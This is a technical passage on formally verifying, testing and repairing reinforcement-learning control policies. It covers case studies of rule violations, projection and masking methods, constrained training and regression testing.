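The 2026 survey includes a comparison of methods for mapping the states that break a rule in a collision-avoidance task. An exact method took 6,352 seconds, while ε-ProVe mapped about 90.5% of those states in 0.65 seconds, with an error of 0.02%. A map with a small error can help an engineer see where a policy fails, but it doesn't prove that the policy complies everywhere else.

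The violation measure gives every state in the region equal weight, so it can differ greatly from the violation rate in use. In the navigation study, the rule about obstacles in front covers states with very short front readings, whatever the other ten distance readings and the goal position. A policy could drive forward in most of that region and still rarely collide, if it normally turns away before it gets that close. Conversely, the driving policy's earlier fault filled only 0.1% of its input space but affected 20% of its steps on the motorway. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* suggests using the measure to estimate the probability of an unsafe action, but this works only if the states in use are spread evenly over the region.

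### Three hundred colonoscopy policies

An early study shows that the same policies can fare very differently on task success and verification. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation*, Corsi, Marzari and colleagues (2023) trained policies to steer a simulated camera capsule through a colon. Each policy received the camera image as a 4×4 grid of brightness values between 0 and 1, and chose to steer up, down, left, right or not at all.

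A bright edge in the image usually means that the wall of the colon is close on that side. Steering towards the wall could perforate it, so Corsi and colleagues wrote four rules, one for each edge. For example, if all four squares in the top row are between 0.8 and 1 and the other twelve are between 0 and 0.6, the policy must not steer up.

They trained some policies with PPO and others with a constrained version that maximizes

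$$J_r - \lambda\,(J_c - d)$$

where $J_r$ is the expected return, $J_c$ is the expected cost of touching the wall and $d$ is an allowance. Training adjusts the weight $\lambda$, so contact with the wall becomes more expensive while the cost exceeds the allowance. The cost counts contact with the wall. It doesn't count forbidden steering, so the constrained training targets the four rules only indirectly.

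Corsi and colleagues selected the most successful of 5,000 trained policies and ran a verifier on 300 for each method. The table shows how many policies had at least one violation.

| Rule | Standard PPO | Constrained PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Don't steer up when the top is bright | 300 | 221 |
| Don't steer down when the bottom is bright | 246 | 198 |
| Don't steer left when the left is bright | 80 | 53 |
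| Don't steer right when the right is bright | 167 | 161 |
| Policies that satisfied all four rules | 0 | 3 |

Both methods reached the end of every simulated colon in all trials, so success rates did not reveal these violations. Constrained training reduced violations of every rule, but only three of the 300 policies it produced satisfied all four. Corsi and colleagues tentatively suggest that the standard policies failed the first rule because they rarely saw a bright upper edge during training.

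In one counterexample, the policy chose a permitted action for one image and a forbidden action for another that differed by just 0.18 in a single square. Testing only the first image would have missed the violation.

The counts don't measure how often the policies would steer towards the wall in practice, because one forbidden action anywhere in the region is enough to fail a policy. Some violations occurred during simulated runs, mostly at sharp bends. The proofs for the three successful policies also cover fewer states than the wording of the rules suggests. If one square in the top row has a brightness of 0.79, or if both the top and the left of the image are bright, the state lies outside all four regions and the proofs don't apply.

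### Comparing actions across a region

More recent work uses verification to check relational properties of neural policies. *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (Zangooei, Weil and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool, diffRL, and applies it to three controllers. Pensieve chooses the quality of a streamed video, CMARS divides radio capacity between groups of mobile users, and Aurora adjusts how fast a computer sends data.

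| Controller | Inputs | Actions | Size of network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve | 25 | 6 video qualities | 27,142 or 103,174 parameters |
| CMARS | 19 | 15 or 30 amounts of capacity | 2 or 3 hidden layers of 32 neurons |
| Aurora | 9 | Any change in sending rate | 3 hidden layers of 128 neurons |

One property for Pensieve is that a small rise in measured network speed must not cause a large drop in video quality. To check it, diffRL joins two copies of the network and gives the second copy the same inputs as the first, except for the higher speed. A verifier then searches for inputs that make the two copies choose a forbidden pair of actions. Quality can fall by at least three of its six levels in six ways, so diffRL splits the property into six searches. If none has a solution, the property holds throughout the region. For CMARS with 30 actions, some properties required 105 searches.

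Zangooei and colleagues allowed 600 seconds per search and used up to three tools: Marabou, α,β-CROWN and Gurobi, a general-purpose optimizer. When they restricted each Pensieve input to the middle 60% or 80% of its range, the tools settled most searches. With the full ranges, many more searches ran out of time. The two Pensieve networks earned almost the same reward throughout training, but the smaller one had about 45% fewer undecided searches. So if two policies perform equally well, the smaller one is usually the better candidate for verification.

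The tools also succeeded on different problems. For the larger Pensieve network, about 60% of the settled searches were finished in time by only one tool. Using several tools also helps check the proofs, which is useful because *SoundnessBench* exposed bugs in both Marabou and α,β-CROWN.

For Aurora, all three tools proved all three properties when each input was restricted to the middle 70% of its range. With the full ranges, Gurobi found a violation of every property, while the other two ran out of time. A figure of 70% makes the first result sound broader than it is. With nine inputs, the restricted region contains only

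$$0.7^9 \approx 0.04$$

or 4% of the full region's volume. It leaves out every state in which even one input is unusually high or low.

In the most striking counterexample, changes of at most 0.001 in inputs scaled from 0 to 1 raised CMARS's allocation on a lightly loaded network from 3 units to 29. Both amounts are permitted, so a test of either action on its own would pass. Among the CMARS policies with 15 actions, the one with three hidden layers broke the properties considerably more often than the one with two.

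Zangooei and colleagues also checked Pensieve at several points during training. In the larger network, violations of the network-speed property generally became less common, but a few remained at the end. Some searches that proved the property at one checkpoint found a violation at a later one. A proof therefore applies only to the weights that were checked, and further training requires a new proof.

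### Several steps, memory and random actions

The evidence on speed comes mostly from small networks. The 2026 survey compares tools on CartPole, a simulated lunar lander and two aircraft tasks, using fully connected ReLU networks with discrete actions. Methods based on output bounds scaled better than exact solvers as the number of properties grew. The comparison provides no direct evidence about large policies that take camera images as input.

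Verification becomes much harder when a rule covers a whole episode. The verifier must then model the environment as well as the policy, and looseness in the bounds builds up from step to step. Suppose a policy receives an error $x$, outputs $a = -x/2$, and the next error is $x + a$. The error halves at every step, so an error that starts between 0 and 1 lies between 0 and 0.125 after three steps. Interval arithmetic that treats $x$ and $a$ as independent gives very different ranges:

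| Step | True range | Calculated range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 0 to 0.25 | −1 to 1.25 |
| 3 | 0 to 0.125 | −1.625 to 1.75 |

Better methods keep more of the relationship between state and action, but their bounds also become more conservative over longer periods, according to Marzari and colleagues. The survey found no standard benchmark for rules that cover several steps.

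Policies with memory cause a related problem, because their actions depend on earlier observations as well as the current one. A verifier can treat the memory's contents as extra inputs, but it will then check combinations that no real history could produce. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, are also difficult to verify because they use softmax, which doesn't split into a small number of linear cases as ReLU does.

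Softmax is also an obstacle when a policy samples discrete actions. Zangooei and colleagues avoid it by checking only the action with the highest score, so their proofs for Pensieve and CMARS don't cover versions that sample their actions.

For a limit on the probability of one forbidden action, there is a way around this. If some permitted action's score $z_p$ exceeds the forbidden action's score $z_f$ by enough, the forbidden action's probability cannot be higher than $\delta$:

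$$z_p - z_f \ge \ln\frac{1-\delta}{\delta} \quad \Rightarrow \quad \Pr(\text{forbidden action}) \le \delta$$

For $\delta = 0.001$, the scores must differ by about 6.9. This condition is linear, so an ordinary verifier can check it for a chosen permitted action. It is stricter than necessary when several permitted actions share the probability, so a policy that fails it may still meet the limit.

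For a Gaussian policy with a fixed spread, the limit on probability becomes a limit on the mean, as in the earlier driving example, and an ordinary verifier can check that too. If the network also outputs the spread, the condition is no longer a simple limit on one output.

### States and networks outside the proof

Testers usually define a region with a separate range for each input, so it tends to include states that the policy will never encounter. The robot's region might combine a wall directly ahead with neighbouring distance readings that no real room could produce. These extra states don't weaken a proof, because it still covers all the real ones, but they can prevent a proof if the policy breaks the rule only in an impossible state. As with a random test, the tester should therefore check whether each counterexample could really occur before treating it as a fault in the policy.

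If the counterexample is impossible, the tester can narrow the ranges or add a condition that links the inputs, then run the verifier again. Narrowing a range can also exclude real states, so the final region is worth comparing with a log of states from actual use. If only 60% of the logged states that meet the rule's precondition lie inside the region, the proof doesn't apply to the other 40%.

A proof covers only the property the tester wrote down. Even if it shows that the robot never drives forward into an obstacle, the robot could still turn left into a wall. Verification needs progress properties as much as testing does, because a network with a constant output would satisfy all of Zangooei and colleagues' properties.

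The verified network may also differ from the one in use. Aurora's original network used hyperbolic tangent neurons, which many verifiers can't handle. Zangooei and colleagues therefore analysed a retrained version with ReLU neurons and comparable performance, so their proofs apply only to that version. Rounding can also make networks with identical weights behave differently. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order and precision of a computer's calculations and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier in the study reached wrong conclusions about these networks.

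Szász and colleagues designed their networks to deceive, so their result doesn't show that ordinary policies often behave differently once deployed. But it does show that a proof about exact arithmetic may not hold for the running program. A simple check is to run the deployed policy, including its scaling code, on a few thousand random states from the proved region. If a test fails, either the verifier has a bug or the proof describes a different program, as happened in the steel-rolling audit.

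## Correcting a policy that fails

Random tests, guided searches and verifiers all report a failure as a state and the action the policy chose there. A broken test harness, an impossible state or a badly written rule can produce the same report as a faulty policy, so the tester should find the cause before anyone changes the policy.

### Finding the cause

The checks below run roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

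| Possible cause | Check | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The harness is wrong | Run the deployed program on the same state, outside the harness, and work out the limit by hand | The harness |
| The state is impossible | Recalculate every input that depends on another and compare | The generator |
| The property is wrong | Ask whoever owns the specification what the right action would be | The rule |
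| The policy is at fault | Confirm that the other checks found nothing and that a permitted action exists | The policy or the code that corrects it |

Suppose a test reports an acceleration of 1.9 at a gap of 30 metres, where the driving policy's cap is 1.5. The first check is to run the policy on that state again. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Robotics via Scenario-Based Programming* (Corsi, Yerushalmi and colleagues, 2022) gives a toy example in which a network's output must stay below 40 and a verifier returns the inputs (2, 3). Running the network on those inputs gives 48, which confirms the violation. If the deployed driving program outputs 1.2 instead of 1.9, the test harness has probably skipped a step such as scaling.

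A state is impossible if its inputs contradict each other, for example if the gap was 60 metres a tenth of a second earlier. A state that never appears in the policy's own logs may still be possible.

The property may be wrong if the car ahead is 10 metres per second faster and pulling away. An engineer might then decide that 1.9 is safe and that the cap should depend on both speeds. The engineer should choose the right action before seeing what the policy did, to avoid relaxing a rule just because the policy breaks it.

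If the policy is at fault, the tester should compare the raw and executed actions. If the executed action is forbidden, the code that corrects the policy's actions has also failed and needs fixing first.

### Four repairs

| Repair | What it guarantees | What it needs | Main cost | What to test again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip or mask at run time | Executed actions stay within the range or mask | Fixed limits, or a correct mask in every state | Very little computing time, but return may change | Executed actions, the mask, progress |
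| Project onto the permitted set | Executed actions satisfy the constraint | An explicit constraint and usually a solver | Solver time at each step | Executed actions, the projection code, response time |
| Build the constraint into the output | The network's final output satisfies the constraint, whatever its weights | An explicit constraint of a suitable shape | A new training run | Final outputs, return, progress |
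| Retrain with the constraint | Nothing by itself | A way to detect or score violations | A new training run with an uncertain result | Everything, including any proofs |

Clipping and masking are the quickest repairs because they leave the network unchanged. But clipping each component separately can't enforce a limit on their sum or any other combination of them, and neither can applying tanh to each one. For example, if two components must each lie between −1 and 1 and add up to at most 1, clipping leaves (0.9, 0.8) unchanged even though the sum is 1.7.

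A mask can allow violations if the information behind it is wrong. *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system that learns its mask during training. Episodes with violations were more common early on, when the mask was still inaccurate, and fell to nearly zero later. A learned mask can therefore greatly reduce violations without guaranteeing that there are none.

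A correct mask can still leave the policy with no permitted action. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026) avoids this by removing every group of flight states that has no safe action. Each removal can leave another group without a safe action, so the program repeats this step until there are no more groups to remove. For the robot that can't reverse, this method would remove the dead end and then forbid the move into it. The flight controller's mask enforces hard limits, such as the load on the aircraft, but not the softer operating limits on altitude and speed.

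### A projection by hand

Projection handles limits that link several components. For a raw action $a$, it finds the permitted action $\tilde{a}$ that solves

$$\min_{\tilde{a}}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \tilde{a} - a \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tilde{a}_1 + \tilde{a}_2 \le 1$$

The raw action (0.9, 0.8) exceeds the limit by 0.7. The shortest route back to the line $a_1 + a_2 = 1$ is at right angles to it, so both components fall by the same amount, 0.35. The executed action is therefore (0.55, 0.45), about 0.49 away from the raw action. Lowering only the first component would also satisfy the limit, but would move the action by 0.7.

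Correcting an action for one constraint at a time can fail when there are several. Suppose the action has a third component, each component must lie between 0 and 1, and their sum must not exceed 1. Projecting (0.9, 0.8, 0) onto the sum limit alone lowers each component by about 0.23, which makes the third negative. Clipping the third back to 0 gives (0.67, 0.57, 0), whose sum is 1.23, still above 1. The program has to solve for all the limits together, which gives (0.55, 0.45, 0).

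Larger problems usually need a solver, but the solver can add little delay. Hung, Sun and Hsieh (2025), in *Efficient Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Acceptance-Rejection Method and Augmented MDPs*, timed a projection-based policy on HalfCheetah at about 212 seconds per million steps, or about 0.2 milliseconds per step. A delay that short hardly matters for a controller that acts ten times a second, but it adds up over millions of training steps.

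Projection also works best when the permitted set is convex. If a car may steer left or right of an obstacle but not straight at it, a raw action that steers straight ahead can be equally close to the nearest permitted actions on both sides. The solver may then switch between left and right from one step to the next.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) defines a perfect safety filter $\phi$ by two conditions that translate directly into properties:

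$$\phi(s, a) \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s) \ \text{ for every } a, \qquad \phi(s, a) = a \ \text{ for every } a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)$$

The generator should draw both permitted and forbidden actions. Code that replaced every action with zero would pass the first test wherever zero is permitted, but fail the second. For a projection, a third test can draw random permitted actions and check that none is closer to the raw action than the one the code returned.

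### Where projection belongs in training

Adding projection to a trained policy changes the states it visits, so its return may fall. Training with the projection in place can help the policy adapt, but the result depends on how training uses the raw action.

Many algorithms train a second network, called a critic, to predict the return that follows an action. They then adjust the policy towards actions with high predicted returns. In the example above, the critic could learn from the raw action (0.9, 0.8) or the executed action (0.55, 0.45).

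*Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* (Kasaura, Miura and colleagues, 2023) compared these choices in an early benchmark of 13 algorithms, with ten training runs per setting. The table gives average returns for versions of TD3, an algorithm that learns deterministic policies. The last two columns show methods that build the constraint into the network's output.

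| Task | Critic sees executed action | Critic sees raw action | Raw action plus penalty | α-projection | Radial squashing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, disc limit | −4.65 | 17.81 | 19.70 | 18.46 | 18.76 |
| HalfCheetah, power limit | 6,062 | 8,255 | 8,475 | 9,165 | 8,736 |
| Walker2d, two limits | 856 | 3,959 | 4,102 | 3,377 | 3,467 |

A critic trained only on executed actions never learns about the forbidden ones, yet the policy update still relies on its predictions for them. Training the critic on the raw actions fixes this with almost no extra computation. Putting the projection inside the network made training much slower, and Kasaura and colleagues found that it did not clearly improve the policy's return.

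Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) prove in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* that inside and outside projection have the same best achievable return. For A2C, an algorithm whose policies sample their actions, the training updates are also identical. With TD3, outside projection did clearly better on three of four tasks: balancing a quadrotor, managing a building's energy and steering around obstacles. Inside projection did slightly better on the fourth, balancing a pendulum.

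Neither position gives the raw action a reliable push back towards the permitted set, so Markgraf and colleagues also tried penalties on the size of the correction:

$$h = w\, \lVert a - \tilde{a} \rVert^2$$

For the projection above, $w = 1$ gives a penalty of 0.245. When the projection is outside the network, the program subtracts this penalty from the reward. When the projection is inside, the program can either add the penalty to the policy's training loss or train another critic to predict future penalties. The better of these two inside versions matched or beat the penalized outside version on all four tasks, but inside projection took 3 to 12 times as long to compute. The best $w$ varied by task, and a large $w$ seriously reduced the return on the pendulum.

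Outside projection with a modest penalty is therefore a sensible first choice. If the return is still too low, the version that needs more computation is worth trying.

### Building the constraint into the output

A tanh layer guarantees that each action component stays within a fixed range. For constraints that link components, α-projection moves a forbidden action in a straight line towards a chosen point $c$ inside the permitted set and stops at the set's boundary. With $c = (0, 0)$, the action (0.9, 0.8) becomes about (0.53, 0.47), which differs slightly from the nearest permitted action.

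Radial squashing instead shrinks every action towards $c$:

$$a \mapsto c + \tanh\left(\frac{\lVert a - c \rVert}{\lVert b - c \rVert}\right)(b - c)$$

Here $b$ is the point where the line from $c$ through $a$ meets the boundary. The action (0.9, 0.8) becomes about (0.50, 0.44). A permitted action such as (0.3, 0.2) also changes, to about (0.28, 0.18), so radial squashing would fail the second filter test. These changes are harmless if the network trains with the layer in place, but adding the layer after training would alter almost every action.

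Both methods need a point $c$ from which a straight line to any permitted action stays inside the permitted set. They also need testing for return. In the 2023 benchmark, SAC with radial squashing averaged a return of −2.26 on one Reacher constraint, while the other three SAC methods averaged between 14.9 and 18.5.

Policies that sample their actions can also use a truncated distribution, which gives forbidden actions a probability of zero. *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions* applies such distributions to sets of permitted actions that depend on the state.

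### Retraining with rejected actions

ARAM, the method of Hung and colleagues, draws actions from the network until one satisfies the constraint. Checking an action usually takes much less computation than projecting it onto the permitted set. If a share $p$ of draws is permitted in a state, ARAM needs $1/p$ draws on average, which is 1.25 when $p$ is 80% and 100 when $p$ is 1%.

To keep $p$ high, ARAM records each rejected action as a step that leaves the state unchanged, earns no reward and incurs a penalty. Because the forbidden action never runs, a violation can't earn reward that outweighs the penalty, as it could if the action were penalized but still executed.

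Hung and colleagues then sampled 100 raw actions at every step of test episodes and calculated the percentage that were permitted. These percentages are for finished policies, whereas the figures from Brahmanage and colleagues for some of the same methods were measured during training.

| Task | DPre+ | NFW | FlowPG | FOCOPS | ARAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 97% | 99% | 98% | 22% | 99% |
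| HalfCheetah | 35% | 97% | 78% | 59% | 78% |
| Ant | 41% | 99% | 83% | 26% | 100% |
| Network traffic | 0% | 92% | 98% | 46% | 94% |
| Bikes, three stations | 25% | 73% | 59% | 45% | 72% |
| Bikes, five stations | 13% | 84% | 68% | 16% | 77% |

ARAM complied with the constraints far more often than DPre+ in most tasks, but NFW complied more often than ARAM on HalfCheetah and the bike tasks. ARAM's main advantage is speed. It usually solved 100 to 100,000 times fewer projection problems than the other methods, and it took 45 to 64 seconds to run a million evaluation steps, compared with 67 to 303 seconds for the other methods tested. More than a fifth of its raw actions on HalfCheetah were still forbidden, so it kept a projection step as a backup during testing.

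FOCOPS, which limits violations only on average, had lower returns than ARAM on all eight tasks in the study, as well as lower compliance. *SB-TRPO* (2025) argues more generally that, under strict limits, existing constrained-training methods either keep violating the limits or lose most of their performance. The paper proposes a rival method, which creates an incentive to stress these weaknesses, but the FOCOPS results are consistent with its claim.

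### When added rules improve performance

Constraints don't always reduce performance. Corsi, Yerushalmi and colleagues trained a small wheeled robot to reach a target without a map, using seven distance readings and three moves. They added rules against turning back and forth on the spot, turning more than 180 degrees, and turning when the way to the target was clear. The average success rate was about 95% with the rules and 87% with standard PPO.

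Each forbidden move added to a penalty, which training balanced against the reward. To keep the robot from learning to do nothing, the program gave the penalty no weight until the success rate passed 60%, and never more than half of the total weight. An ordinary version of the same constrained algorithm, without these adjustments, reduced violations but didn't reach a high success rate.

The rules discouraged wasted movement, so they were aligned with the task's goal. A rule that kept the robot far from walls might have lowered its success rate. Some agents trained without the rules also reached about 95%, so the rules may have made good training runs more common without raising the best achievable result.

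The unwanted behaviour almost disappeared in simulation, but a verifier still found a lot of it. The table covers 60 policies from each method, all with success rates of at least 85%.

| Rule | Standard PPO: violation found | With rules: violation found | With rules: proved | With rules: undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No turning back and forth | 60 | 22 | 38 | 0 |
| No turns over 180 degrees | 51 | 0 | 41 | 19 |
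| No turning when the way is clear | 60 | 9 | 34 | 17 |

Retraining removed every violation of the first rule from 38 policies, but 22 others still had at least one. Nothing in the training showed which policies still violated the rule, so each retrained policy needs to be checked individually.

### Limiting the change from a tested policy

Retraining can also introduce faults that the old policy didn't have. Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, limit this risk by keeping a new policy close to one that has already done well in tests. If the new policy never makes any action more than $\alpha$ times as likely as the old one does, then

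$$\epsilon_{\text{new}} \le \epsilon_{\text{old}}\, \alpha^{T}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the probability of a violation in an episode and $T$ is the maximum number of steps. Each step can make a given failing path at most $\alpha$ times as likely, so $T$ steps multiply its probability by at most $\alpha^T$.

In their experiment, a simulated robot had to reach a goal within 21 steps without entering a hazard. About 10,000 episodes with the old policy gave an upper bound of 0.9% on its violation rate. With $\alpha = 1.12$, the bound for the new policy rose to about 10%, while its successful episodes were on average only 2% shorter than the old policy's. With $\alpha$ at about 1.25, the bound reached 100% and was useless.

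The bound is far too pessimistic here. Tests of 1,000 episodes put the upper limit at about 2.5% over the same range of $\alpha$, and one version of the new policy stayed at that limit even at $\alpha = 100$, with episodes about 14% shorter. The bound is even more pessimistic for longer episodes, since with 100 steps an $\alpha$ of 1.12 multiplies the old bound by more than 80,000.

The method's advantage is that the bound is available before the new policy runs, and the correction takes only milliseconds per step. The method requires policies that sample their actions. Because the bound covers failures over a whole episode, a limit on single actions still needs a separate test.

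### Regression tests

After any repair, the tester should rerun every earlier counterexample. The record of each counterexample should contain the state in physical units, the raw and executed actions, the versions of the policy and the rule, and the mask and previous action if the rule uses them. In Hypothesis, an `@example` decorator above a test makes the test try a stored state on every run. Hypothesis also saves recent failures automatically, but a change to the generator can make them unusable.

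A policy that passes the stored states may have learned the right action at those points and still fail close by, especially if the team has added those states to the training data. For a failure at 20 metres per second and a gap of 30 metres, the tester could draw 299 new states with speeds from 18 to 22 metres per second and gaps from 27 to 33 metres. If the policy passes on all of them, its violation rate in that area is below about 1% with 95% confidence.

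The repair may also have caused violations in other states, so the team should rerun the full random test with a new seed. Reusing the old seed would produce the same states, and the team could end up fitting the policy to those states.

Tests need to report results for raw and executed actions separately. Suppose a retrained driving policy, like the old one, produces no forbidden executed actions in 3,000 fresh states, but its forbidden raw actions have risen from 6 to 90. The correcting code now has to change actions 15 times as often, and a test of executed actions alone would not have shown the increase.
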